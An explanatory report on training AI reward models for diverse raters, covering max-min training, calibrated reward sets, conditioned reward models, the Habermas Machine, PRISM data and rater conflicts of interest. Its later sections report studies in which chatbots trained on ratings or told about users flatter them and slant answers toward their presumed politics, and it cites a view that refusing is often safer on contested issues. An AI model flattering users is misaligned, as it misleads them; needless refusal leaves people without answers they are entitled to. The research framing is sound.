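At every uneven ratio, the single reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would. Chatbots trained on a 10:1 mix won 45% to 46% of comparisons with the untrained chatbot when GPT-4 judged by the minority's preferences. Max-min chatbots won between 54.5% and 60% for all six groups tested. However, the max-min chatbots seem to have learned from evenly balanced groups, so the single reward model trained at 1:1 is a fairer comparison. Their advantage over that model ranged from 0.8 to 8 percentage points, on a test of only 50 prompts.

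The max-min rule also depends on an arbitrary zero point for each group's scores. Adding a constant to all of a group's scores doesn't change its predicted choices, but it does change how well off the group appears. Suppose opponents score A at 0.69 and B at −0.69, and supporters do the reverse. The rule then recommends each answer half the time. If the developer adds 1 to both of the supporters' scores, the supporters appear better off, and the rule recommends A 86% of the time. The developer therefore needs a common zero point, such as each group's average score for the untrained chatbot's answers. *MPO* (2025) notes that max-min training is also unstable, because it balances competing objectives, and expensive, because it requires training several reward models.

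### Declared groups and inferred groups

Chakraborty and colleagues didn't tell their algorithm which group each rater belonged to. It inferred the groups from the ratings, using a method called expectation-maximisation:

1. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each.
2. The algorithm assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices.
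3. It retrains each model on the raters assigned to it.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the groups stop changing.

After four rounds, the algorithm had sorted all the simulated raters correctly. Real raters are probably harder to sort, because they follow their own preferences less consistently than GPT-4 follows an instruction.

The method also needs several comparisons from each rater. With only the car-free question, it would put the 62 raters who chose A in one group and the 38 who chose B in the other. Everyone in each group would then agree, which makes the two sides look more divided than they are. If each rater instead answered five such questions, each side split 80 to 20 on every one, and the answers were independent, a rater would have a 94% chance of agreeing with their side's majority on at least three of the five.

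Declared groups don't have this problem. A developer can also recruit more members of a small group and compare the groups with population figures. But people who share a label may not share preferences, as the comparison with value profiles showed.

### Matching the raters' split without groups

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, object to fixed groups of either kind. They argue that preferences change with context, that raters who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that narrow groups may have too few ratings. Their method needs only the share of raters who preferred each answer, without group labels or a record of which rater made which choice.

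They train a set of reward models whose votes should split as the raters' votes did. Each model j has a weight α<sub>j</sub>, and the weights add up to 1. The models' share for A is

p̂ = Σ α<sub>j</sub> × (1 if model j scores A above B, otherwise 0)

The set is perfectly calibrated if p̂ equals the raters' share p for every pair of answers. The calibration error is the average of (p̂ − p)².

Models trained on declared groups can fail this test. In the car-free example, two models weighted 70 to 30 would give A 70% of the vote, although only 62% of raters chose it, because each model's full weight goes to the answer most of its group chose. Weights of 62 and 38 would match the raters' split on this question but might not on others.

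A fairly small set of models is enough for approximate calibration. Suppose a developer could draw k raters at random and copy each one's preferences exactly. The expected squared error in the share for A would be p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one possible draw must have an error no larger than the average, so some set of 25 models has a squared error of 0.01 or less, a typical miss of 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove a bound of this kind, and also that no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set in general unless P = NP.

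In practice, they add one model at a time and train each on the disagreement that the earlier ones leave unexplained. They tested this on four datasets with an average of 3.5 to 10 judgements per comparison. One of the datasets used scores from other models in place of human raters. Sets of two to four models were better calibrated than any single model could be, and the gains levelled off at about six models.

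This comparison put the single model at a disadvantage by counting its whole vote for one answer. An ordinary reward model can represent a 62–38 split, but the last step of RLHF largely erases that split, so counting whole votes is a reasonable guide to how the finished chatbot would behave.

The method requires several raters for each comparison, which most of InstructGPT's data lacked. It also can't identify who holds which view. A developer can show users several answers from the resulting chatbots, let users choose a chatbot, or pick one at random in proportion to its weight. For highly contested issues, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

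### What group-specific training changes

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much it matters whose ratings a chatbot learns from. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

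The researchers then trained separate versions of seven language models on each group's ratings, using DPO instead of explicit reward models. GPT-4o-mini scored the results. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness scores by 0.049, and training on white participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised them by 0.046. For toxicity, the researchers also varied the rating scale and how they combined ratings.

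| Comparison | Extra reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale instead of a binary one | 0.044 |
| All ratings kept instead of a majority vote | 0.084 |
| All ratings kept instead of only unanimous ones | 0.203 |

The method of combining ratings therefore mattered more than the raters' gender. Having less data may explain part of the last difference, since raters disagreed on 85% of the answers. But it doesn't explain all of it, because averaging the ratings and picking one rater at random both leave one rating per answer, yet averaging lowered the score by 0.229 and random choice by only 0.146.

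All these results measure toxicity and emotional awareness by a single standard, GPT-4o-mini's. They show that group-specific training changes a chatbot's behaviour, but not that women prefer the chatbot trained on women's ratings. Agreement within the groups was also limited, ranging on toxicity from 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025), in *Hope vs. Hate*, split raters by declared party. The study used 3,750 YouTube comments on news videos about LGBTQ+ issues. A Republican, a Democrat and an independent each labelled every comment as positive towards the LGBTQ+ community ("hope speech"), negative, neutral or irrelevant. The researchers trained one classifier on each party's labels, then ran all three on 50,000 new comments from each of three news channels. The table shows agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa).

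| Pair | Human raters | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat and independent | 0.477 | 0.670 |
| Democrat and Republican | 0.408 | 0.572 |
| Republican and independent | 0.396 | 0.573 |

The classifiers reproduced the pattern among the raters, with Republicans furthest from the other two groups. They agreed with one another more than the raters did, probably because each had learned from many people, so individual quirks averaged out. However, the two columns cover different comments. Each comment also had only one rater from each party, so the study can't show how often two Republicans would agree, and therefore how much of the disagreement is due to party.

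Splitting did preserve some data that a majority vote would lose. All three raters chose different labels for 11.3% of the comments. Pofcher and colleagues had to leave these comments out when training the classifier on majority labels, but could use them to train the party-specific ones.

### Separate scores as a measuring tool

A developer can also keep groups' ratings separate to learn where the groups agree, without training separate models. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall did this in a 2025 study of political slant. They asked 10,007 Americans to compare the slant of anonymised answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that the study collected 180,126 evaluations.

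*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Republicans and Democrats both saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. Republicans perceived a larger slant.

When both groups' scores show a slant in the same direction, the choice of weights can change the size of the combined slant but not its direction. The developer can then act on the finding without first deciding how much each party should count. But the parties don't always agree. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* describes a later round of the study in which Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in only three of five major models. For the other two, whether the model is judged to be slanted could depend on the weights.

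These scores measure perceptions, and Hall acknowledges that an accurate answer may not seem neutral. But separate scores are more informative about perceptions than a pooled average, which would partly depend on how many members of each party the researchers recruited.

### Groups with few raters

Each split leaves less data for each reward model. If a share p of n raters chooses A, and their choices are independent, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly

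1 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

The standard error is 0.21 for the whole car-free pool, 0.30 for the 70 opponents and 0.46 for the 30 supporters. If the pool had only five supporters, their standard error would be 1.12, almost as large as the gap of 1.39 that the developer wants to measure. MaxMin-RLHF would then give priority to a group whose preferences had been estimated very imprecisely.

One remedy is to learn what the groups have in common from everyone's ratings, as SharedRep-RLHF does. Freedman's jurors, built from shared scoring functions, also need little data from each person. But they can't represent a preference that isn't a weighted average of those functions, however many ratings the person gives.

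*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* uses specialised subnetworks, a compromise between splitting and a single model. These still worked better with more ratings for each demographic combination. The study also tested filling gaps with ratings from a language model answering as a member of the group. These ratings matched human ones only moderately well, and they risk replacing a small group's views with a stereotype of them.

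### People in several groups

A supporter of car-free streets may also be over 60 and live outside the city. If each of these groups has its own chatbot, the developer has to choose which one to give this person. Making a separate group for every combination doesn't scale, because ten yes-or-no characteristics produce up to 1,024 combinations.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an algorithm for overlapping groups. The algorithm keeps a provisional set of answer probabilities for each group. When a user arrives, it combines the probabilities for all of that user's groups, collects one comparison from the user and updates those probabilities. After enough comparisons, no fixed mix of answers would be much more popular with any group than the answers that group's members receive.

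Adding more groups has little effect on this guarantee, but it is weaker for small groups. The possible error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of users in the group, so it is about ten times larger for a group that makes up 1% of users than for the whole population.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group received about 93% of the satisfaction it would have received from the best fixed choice for that group, compared with 78% under a method that ignored groups. This works because the algorithm can serve different coffees to different people. The algorithm wouldn't determine what a single chatbot should tell everyone, and it requires users' group memberships during both training and use.

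### Hardened divisions

Training a chatbot for each group could also push the groups further apart. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained versions of four language models to match the most common survey answers of 13 American groups, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. When groups' most common answers differed, training with DPO raised the rate at which a model picked its own group's answer from 29.1% to 40.6%. The rate for the other groups' answers fell slightly, from 29.1% to 28.0%.

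Zhao and colleagues' design encouraged this separation. They left out questions on which all the compared groups had the same most common answer, and they trained on only each group's most common answer, which ignored minority views within the group. A reward model trained on all of a group's comparisons would exaggerate the differences between groups less.

Every group's model improved, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups widened, significantly for politics, gender and marital status. Training also changed how readily the models flattered users or gave in to their mistakes. These changes differed by group, so separate chatbots could differ in reliability as well as opinion.

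Hall sees an advantage in letting people choose among chatbots with different political views, because no company would then dictate values to everyone. But Hall also worries that such chatbots would tell people only what they already believe. The slant study suggests that many people don't want this. Free Systems reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers much higher in quality when evaluators considered them unslanted than when they considered them slanted towards either party. People may have called answers unslanted partly because they liked them. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers instructed models to be neutral. According to Harrison, users found the resulting answers less biased and better.

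Halpern and colleagues propose keeping the set of reward models small and removing those that disagree unusually often with raters. They prove that removing such outliers need not worsen calibration much, but the guarantee is weak when raters are divided. Even if the set starts out perfectly calibrated, the guarantee keeps the typical error within 10 percentage points only if every removed model disagrees with raters more than 11 times as often as the best possible model does. In their four datasets, the minority side of a vote averaged 16% to 37% of raters, so no model could disagree that often. Removing models more freely might also eliminate the views of a small minority.

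A developer can avoid separate chatbots by splitting raters only while training the reward models. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) supports separating groups at this stage because averaging their preferences systematically disadvantages minorities, but it leaves the effects on a deployed chatbot to future work. The developer could then use the separate scores to look for an answer that both sides rate highly. In the car-free case, that might be a third answer that, unlike A or B, sets out the arguments for and against.

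## Conditioning: a reward model that reads the rater's stated view

An ordinary reward model computes a score r(x, y) from a prompt x and an answer y. A conditioned reward model computes

r(x, y, s)

where s describes the rater. The description can be an identification number, a list of demographic attributes or a paragraph in which the rater explains an opinion. The Bradley-Terry formula and the training penalty stay the same, except that the predicted probability of a choice now depends on who is choosing.

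On the car-free question, conditioning on a yes-or-no stance would give the same two reward gaps as training separate reward models. Conditioning has a clearer advantage when s is a written opinion, because two raters rarely write the same paragraph, so a separate model for each paragraph would have almost no data.

As with splitting, the developer has to decide whose scores to use and how to combine them. The developer can use the description of whoever is asking, so that different users get different answers, or calculate scores for everyone in a group and choose one answer for all of them.

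### Writing a statement that a group can accept

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, took the second option. Their system, built at DeepMind, writes statements that people with different political opinions might all endorse. It works in four steps:

1. Four or five people in the UK each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower speed limits.
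2. A language model with 70 billion parameters reads the opinions and writes 16 draft statements.
3. A reward model reads the question, one participant's opinion and one draft, and predicts how much that participant would agree with the draft. It does this for every participant and every draft.
4. The system combines each draft's scores into a measure of group welfare, normally the average, and shows participants the draft with the highest welfare.

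Of the 3,211 participants, 1,524 supplied training data. They rated each statement twice on a seven-point scale of agreement, and the researchers discarded the ratings of the least consistent third. The researchers then turned each remaining person's ratings into comparisons between pairs of statements, leaving out pairs whose ratings differed by a point or less, which produced 10,434 comparisons. Some statements drew on only three or four of a group's five opinions, so the reward model was also trained on people's reactions to statements that left out their own opinions.

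The reward model predicted participants' choices on new questions better than six simple rules did. One rule always chose the longer statement, and the other five chose the statement whose wording was closest to the participant's opinion. The comparison doesn't show how much the written opinions helped, because it didn't include a reward model that read the statement without the opinion. A second round of data collection improved accuracy by only about one percentage point.

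Participants preferred the system's statements to those of the same language model without fine-tuning more than 70% of the time. They preferred its best statement to the best opinion by another group member 65% of the time, and 59.5% of the time on topics absent from training. On questions that initially divided the group, the system found a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with in 40.8% of cases.

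Most of this success may be due to the language model that wrote the drafts. The full system did only slightly better than a version without the reward model, which showed participants a single unselected draft. Bakker and colleagues describe this advantage as similar to the full system's advantage over a much smaller version, which it beat 59.4% of the time.

In another test, the researchers secretly left out some participants' opinions. Participants whose opinions were included agreed with the system's statements more than the others did, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale, while the two groups rated the writing quality almost the same. So the system was responding to particular opinions and not just writing well. But both the language model and the reward model received the opinions as input, so the difference could have come from the drafting, the scoring or both.

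This reward model works for people who were not in its training data, needing only a paragraph from each new participant. Jury learning can predict the judgments only of raters in its dataset.

### How the welfare rule changes the winner

Suppose a reward model predicts that three people would score one draft 4, 4 and 1, and another 3, 3 and 2.5. The first draft would please two people a lot and the third person very little, while the second draft would be acceptable to all three.

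| Rule | First draft (4, 4, 1) | Second draft (3, 3, 2.5) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9 | 8.5 | First |
| Product | 16 | 22.5 | Second |
| Minimum | 1 | 2.5 | Second |
| Majority vote | 2 votes | 1 vote | First |

The first three rules belong to one family that Bakker and colleagues take from welfare economics. If u<sub>i</sub> is person i's score and n is the number of people, group welfare is

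W<sub>α</sub> = [(1/n) Σ u<sub>i</sub><sup>1−α</sup>]<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>

A higher α penalizes inequality more. At α = 0 the formula gives the average, which ranks drafts in the same order as the sum. As α approaches 1 it approaches the geometric mean, which ranks them in the same order as the product, and as α grows without limit it approaches the minimum. In this example, the winner changes when α is about 0.4. The reward model's predictions are the same for every α, so the developer's choice of α decides which draft wins.

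However, Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between the average, the product and the minimum when they tested them on real groups. In the only comparison that stood out, statements chosen by the average pleased the least satisfied person more than those chosen by the minimum, the opposite of what the minimum is meant to achieve. They suggest that the average already favoured statements with broad appeal. All 16 drafts also came from a model trained on highly rated consensus statements, so perhaps few of them pleased most of a group at one person's expense, in which case the choice of rule would make little difference.

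The reward model learned from comparisons, which may also have weakened the test. Comparisons can't reveal the zero point of each person's scores, so it is arbitrary, yet the minimum depends on it, as with MaxMin-RLHF. Adding a constant to one person's scores doesn't change which draft has the larger sum, but multiplying them can. If the third person's scores doubled to 2 and 5, the second draft would win by 11 to 10. Bakker and colleagues assumed for simplicity that scores were comparable between people.

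### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version of the system, the Habermas Machine, which avoids this assumption by using rankings. The reward model still scores each draft for each participant, but the system keeps only the order of the scores and uses it as that participant's vote in a simulated election.

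*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* identifies the voting rule as the Schulze method, which compares drafts two at a time. A draft that beats every other by majority wins. If majorities form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method favours the draft with the strongest chain of victories. Near-identical drafts can't split the vote. A reason the essay gives for abandoning sums is that participants could gain influence by exaggerating how much they like or dislike an option. Rankings prevent this, but they discard real differences in intensity. In the example above, the first draft wins by two votes to one, however strongly the third person objects.

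The simulated election only produces a shortlist. Participants rank the shortlisted statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner. Participants then write criticisms of the winning statement, the system drafts revised statements, and they vote again.

Across all the experiments, 5,734 people took part. The table shows the main results.

| Test | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
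| The machine's statement against a human mediator's | 439 | Participants preferred the machine's 56% of the time |
| Revised statement against the first one | 1,692 | Participants preferred the revised one 64–68% of the time |
| Agreement within groups, before and after using the machine | The same 1,692 | Rose by about 8 percentage points |
| Agreement within groups, before and after reading one another's opinions | 372 | No change |
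| Online citizens' assembly | 200, representative of the UK | Agreement rose, as in the other groups |

The human mediators were participants with some training and a bonus for winning, not professionals. Their statements were shorter than the machine's, but participants still agreed more with the machine's when the researchers controlled for length. Independent judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

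Tessler and colleagues also measured how closely the statements matched each side's position. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the criticism stage. The extra weight seems to have come from the minority's written objections rather than the voting rule, which counted everyone equally. Participants' own opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

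A simulated election is fair only if the reward model predicts everyone's vote equally well. The essay warns that the model may misread people who struggle to express their views or who write in non-standard English. The model's training sample of 2,110 people also included too few over-65s. Lowmanstone and colleagues found that models predict unusual raters worst, so the votes the system miscounts may be those of dissenters.

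Critics question the goal as well as the method. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) argues that the design oversimplifies deliberation and gives people a secondary role. *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (Volpe) questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and whether it is morally inclusive. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) concludes from such criticisms that endorsement alone is a poor measure of deliberation, because participants should also be able to trace and contest how a statement represents them. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement without having come to share one view, because it describes their disagreement fairly.

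The criticism of endorsement applies to any reward model that predicts agreement. Many people can agree with a statement because it is vague, and the essay warns that larger groups might end up with short, bland statements. They can also agree with it because it repeats a mistake they share. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement.

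### PRISM and the models trained on it

Both DeepMind systems collect each rater's opinion on the exact question under discussion. Chatbot developers can't do that for every prompt, so they need a more general description of each rater. The main public source of such descriptions is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues published in 2024 in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*.

Participants first completed a survey in which they reported their demographics, described their values in their own words, wrote instructions for how an AI should behave, and rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity. They then held up to six conversations with chatbots: two on any subject, two on something that mattered to them, and two on a controversial topic. In the first round of each conversation, they rated answers from up to four models on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".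 The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models and links every rating to the survey answers of the person who gave it.

This lets researchers compare what people say they want with what they choose. The importance participants gave a quality in the survey only weakly predicted its importance in their conversations, though Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues note that the task's design may partly explain this. *Drift* (2025) similarly cautions that the profiles may not match the preferences behind the ratings. It also considers PRISM's data, at most 50 ratings per person, too little for a reliable reward model of each individual.

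Some researchers have trained on PRISM's real ratings. *P-GenRM* (2026), for example, describes a personalised reward model that writes an evaluation before giving a score. Others have used only the survey. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), GPT-4o role-played PRISM's participants and produced about 110,000 artificial preferences. A reward model trained on these learns what GPT-4o predicts such people would like.

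*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test with real people. Two years after the original PRISM study, 530 participants returned and talked to four versions of Llama without knowing which was which. The first was the generic model. The second was trained with DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings. The third was trained on the same ratings but also received a numerical code for each participant, adjusted during training to fit that person's ratings. The fourth was a generic model with a written description of the participant in its prompt.

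| Model | Chosen as best first answer (chance is 25%) | Rating compared with the generic model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings, with a personal code | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Generic, with a written description | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from learning from a diverse group of people, and identifying the person asking added only about 1.5 points. The written description made the model less popular, largely by shortening its answers.

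The study also tested how well GPT-4o could predict participants' preferences when given their demographics and their statements of what they valued and wanted from AI. After reading a participant's four conversations, GPT-4o identified that person's favourite model 40% of the time, while participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. The study didn't test GPT-4o without the demographics and statements, so part of its success could come from recognising answers that most people like.

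### Describing a group in the prompt

If a developer already has an ordinary reward model, the easiest form of conditioning is to add a description to the prompt. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used questions from American opinion surveys to test whether this brings a reward model's opinions closer to those of a particular group. Elle converted each reward model's scores for the possible answers into percentages, then measured how closely these matched the percentages of the group's members who had chosen each answer.

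Elle tried three kinds of description: a short biography, such as a statement that the writer was born female; an instruction to answer as a member of the group; and a survey question about the relevant trait, followed by the answer. The effect sizes were 0.086 for the biography, 0.148 for the instruction and 0.064 for the survey question, all of which Elle considers small. Most of the reward models matched the groups better without any description. The descriptions had unpredictable effects on stereotyping. Of five reward models, two became more likely to reward stereotyped sentences, one became less likely and two changed little.

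These results show the limits of describing a rater to a reward model that was never trained to use such descriptions, so they don't show that conditioned training fails. Bakker and colleagues' reward model learned from thousands of examples how a person's opinion relates to that person's ratings. Tessler and colleagues found that their trained system outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that they had only prompted. Elle's reward models were small by current standards, and most of the data date from 2024. The descriptions were also demographic labels, which usually predict ratings weakly, so a written opinion might have had a larger effect.

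### Telling people what they already believe

People tend to rate an answer more highly if they agree with it, so a conditioned reward model that predicts ratings accurately will give higher scores to answers that match the opinion in s. If the developer uses each user's own description to train the chatbot, the chatbot learns sycophancy, which means telling users what they already think.

The last step of RLHF makes the problem worse by magnifying reward gaps. With the settings from the earlier car-free calculations, the opponents' gap of 1.39 multiplies the odds of recommending answer A (keep cars) by about a million. Opponents would almost never see the case for going car-free, even though 20% of them preferred that answer.

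Training on ratings can make a chatbot more sycophantic even without conditioning. *PRISM-X* reports that the two models trained on people's ratings were more sycophantic than the other two, by half a point on a ten-point scale, although only one of the trained models had personal codes. Participants' ratings were 2.25 points higher for each additional point of sycophancy, after controlling for length and other traits. A description of the user also gives the chatbot more information it can use to flatter them.

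The description can have this effect even if it contains no opinion. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated the influence of a user's identity from that of a stated opinion. They wrote 450 short news items, each with evidence for both a left-leaning and a right-leaning view, and asked 13 chat models to comment. Each prompt included a description of the user as one of nine American political types (such as "Committed Conservatives"), a first-person opinion, both, or neither. Three language models judged how far left or right each comment leaned, on a scale from −10 to +10.

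All 13 models shifted towards the presumed politics of the user's type, even when the user had expressed no opinion. Most also shifted towards a stated opinion, but the models that responded most to user type tended to respond least to stated opinions (a correlation of −0.76). Kimi-K2.5's comments to right-leaning and left-leaning types differed by 15.8 points, but it moved away from stated opinions, with a difference of 5.2 points. For Llama 3.3 70B, the difference was 4.6 points for user type and 10.3 for stated opinion. When a prompt contained both a user type and a stated opinion, the shift was smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts.

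The judges also recorded how the comments were biased.

| What the model knew about the user | Treated one position as the only defensible one | Left out one side's facts or arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 9% |
| Identity | 30% | 20% |
| Opinion | 38% | 28% |
| Identity and opinion | 49% | 39% |

A stated opinion therefore made comments more obviously one-sided than an identity did. Users may find the bias from identity harder to notice, because they haven't stated an opinion for the model to agree with.

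Fu and colleagues studied finished chat models, not reward models, so their results show a risk of conditioning but don't measure it. The test was also limited to American politics, and the language models' judgements correlated only moderately with human ones (0.63) in a check of 100 comments. A developer could easily run a similar test on a conditioned reward model by keeping two answers fixed, changing only the identity or only the opinion in s, and measuring how much the gap between the answers' scores changes. On a factual question, the gap shouldn't change. The safest way to ensure this is to score accuracy with a separate reward model that never receives s.

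Choosing one answer for a whole group also limits sycophancy, because an answer that flatters opponents of car-free streets will score badly with supporters. This protection depends on the group being divided. For about half of the questions in Bakker and colleagues' main evaluation, everyone in the group started on the same side. In such a group, the statement with the highest predicted agreement may repeat what everyone already thinks.

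### A written view or a demographic label

The main argument for using written views is that they reduce guesswork about the rater. If the only data on a rater are that they are 60 and live in a suburb, the model has to infer their opinion on car-free streets from what such people usually think. A rater who writes "close the centre to cars, but keep access for disabled drivers" has stated that opinion, with a qualification that a demographic label or a yes-or-no question would miss. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues similarly included written self-descriptions in PRISM so that participants could say what mattered about them instead of being reduced to demographic categories.

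Fu and colleagues show how labels can mislead a model. When a user described as a committed conservative expressed a left-leaning opinion, two of the models moved almost seven points to the right, in line with the group's usual politics rather than the user's stated opinion. The labels included a description of the group's politics, so a purely demographic label might have had a weaker effect.

People also seem to prefer being asked for their preferences. Participants in *PRISM-X* rated the acceptability of personalisation based on their stated preferences or ratings at 74 out of 100, compared with 52 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history. Adding written information may also work better than using demographics alone. Models given only a participant's demographics received an average rating of 52, while those also given a summary of the person's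 stated preferences and past conversations received 59. This is weak evidence for using written views, because the summary also drew on past ratings and the study describes the differences between its prompting methods as minimal.

Written views favour people who write clearly, and dialect or vocabulary can reveal demographic facts that the developer meant to leave out. Written views are also easier to misstate than a record of past ratings. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments had five minutes to write each opinion and produced 65 words on average, which is reasonable for one policy question but not for each of the thousands of prompts in a preference dataset. A general statement of values, such as the self-descriptions in PRISM or a value profile, covers more prompts, but the model has to infer how those values apply to each one. For example, a rater who values honesty and hard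 work could support or oppose car-free streets.

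## Raters with a stake in the outcome

A rater who writes an opinion on car-free streets may not mention owning a car park. Someone with money at stake may judge less fairly than other raters, but may also know more about the subject. Developers therefore have to decide whether such a stake should reduce a rater's influence, and by how much.

### What counts as a conflict of interest

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine and draws on Thompson's *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993). The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines it as a situation in which a secondary interest might unduly influence a professional's judgement about a primary interest. The primary interest is what the person's role exists to serve, such as patients' welfare or sound research. Secondary interests include money,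 promotion, recognition and favours for friends, and most are legitimate in themselves.

The National Academies stress that a conflict of interest exists whether or not it influences the person, so saying that someone has one describes their situation and doesn't question their honesty. One reason to define conflicts this way is that outsiders can rarely establish people's motives. A developer can find out whether a rater owns a car park, but not whether that is why the rater chose answer A (keep cars) over answer B (go car-free).

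Whether a rater has a conflict of interest also depends on what the ratings are for. A car park owner's income could distort their judgement of which answer is more accurate, but it creates no conflict if the developer only wants to know which answer the owner prefers. If raters hold authority on behalf of the city, a personal stake is a conflict if they should decide impartially, as jurors must, but not if they may choose what benefits them, as voters can.

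An opinion is not a secondary interest. A rater who opposes car-free streets out of concern for disabled drivers gains nothing if A wins. A car park owner has a conflict even if they support car-free streets, and could end it by selling the car park without changing their opinion. If opinions counted as conflicts, only raters who had never thought about the subject would be free of them, and such people often make up an answer on the spot.

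Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) also count ideological stakes as conflicts of interest in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*. They asked economists and a representative sample of Americans how much they believed various research findings, then told them the author had a conflict of interest and asked again. Financial conflicts reduced trust by 27% and political ones by 17%. The effect of political conflicts varied greatly depending on whether the reader and the author supported the same party. A developer who treated opinions as conflicts might likewise be quicker to find them in people with opposing views.

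### Stakes in the topic, the product and the pay

Owning a car park affects a rater's judgement on only a few questions, but a rater who works for the developer or a rival has a stake in every comparison involving one of their employer's chatbots. Hiding which model wrote each answer helps, though employees may recognise the style of their employer's model.

Researchers often rate material for their own papers, and if they built the system they are rating, a good result helps their careers. The closest case in the survey by Barrios and colleagues is a paper whose author has earlier publications that point to the same conclusion. Readers valued such a paper 13% less than an otherwise identical one, the smallest reduction for any type of conflict. The reduction should probably be larger for researchers who rate their own systems, because they control both the system and the ratings.

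The way developers pay raters can also create a conflict of interest. Suppose a rater earns a bonus for agreeing with another rater chosen at random. In the car-free example, where 62 of 100 raters chose A, a vote for A would earn the bonus about 62% of the time and a vote for B about 38%. A supporter of car-free streets who guesses that most raters chose A will earn more by choosing A. If everyone followed this incentive, the recorded vote for A would rise from 62% to 100%, and the raters would appear to agree perfectly.

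A bias that survives averaging because many raters share it need not come from money. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could push many raters' judgements in the same direction, and propose ways to test this, but don't yet have results. Errors that raters share also make the average less precise than the number of raters suggests. If the errors of n raters all have a correlation of ρ with one another, the raters provide as much information as

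n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent raters. With a correlation of only 0.1, 100 raters are worth about nine.

The developer also has a stake, because its decisions about which raters are too biased to include affect its own product. *Democratic Perspectives and Corporate Captures of Crowdsourced Evaluations* argues that AI companies present crowdsourced evaluation as democratic while taking value from the time, labour and data people contribute.

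### Why the people who know most may also be biased

Car mechanics illustrate the problem because their job gives them both relevant knowledge and a conflict of interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* uses them as an uncontroversial example of people whose position gives them better knowledge, since they can tell what is wrong with a car more reliably than its owner can. Cain's dissertation on conflicts of interest, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, uses them as an example of people whose advice deserves some scepticism, since they may recommend costly repairs.

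Standpoint epistemology, or standpoint theory, is the view that some social positions give people an advantage in understanding certain subjects. It usually holds that members of a subordinated group understand matters related to their subordination better than the dominant group does. Wylie and Sismondo's *Standpoint Theory* says its most controversial claim is that a social position can produce a better perspective, not merely a different one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* also describes this advantage as something that can develop, so some people in the right position may never acquire it.

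According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a complete standpoint theory must specify, among other things, which topics a social position gives people an advantage in understanding, what produces that advantage, and whether being in the position is enough to have it. A developer can ask similar questions about raters. The table compares people who have been targets of abuse and are rating abusive messages with car park owners who are rating the accuracy of answers about traffic.

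| Question | Targets of abuse | Car park owners |
|---|---|---|
| What might they know better than others? | Coded insults, veiled threats and their effects | Demand for parking and how drivers respond to prices |
| How did they learn it? | By receiving abuse | By running a car park |
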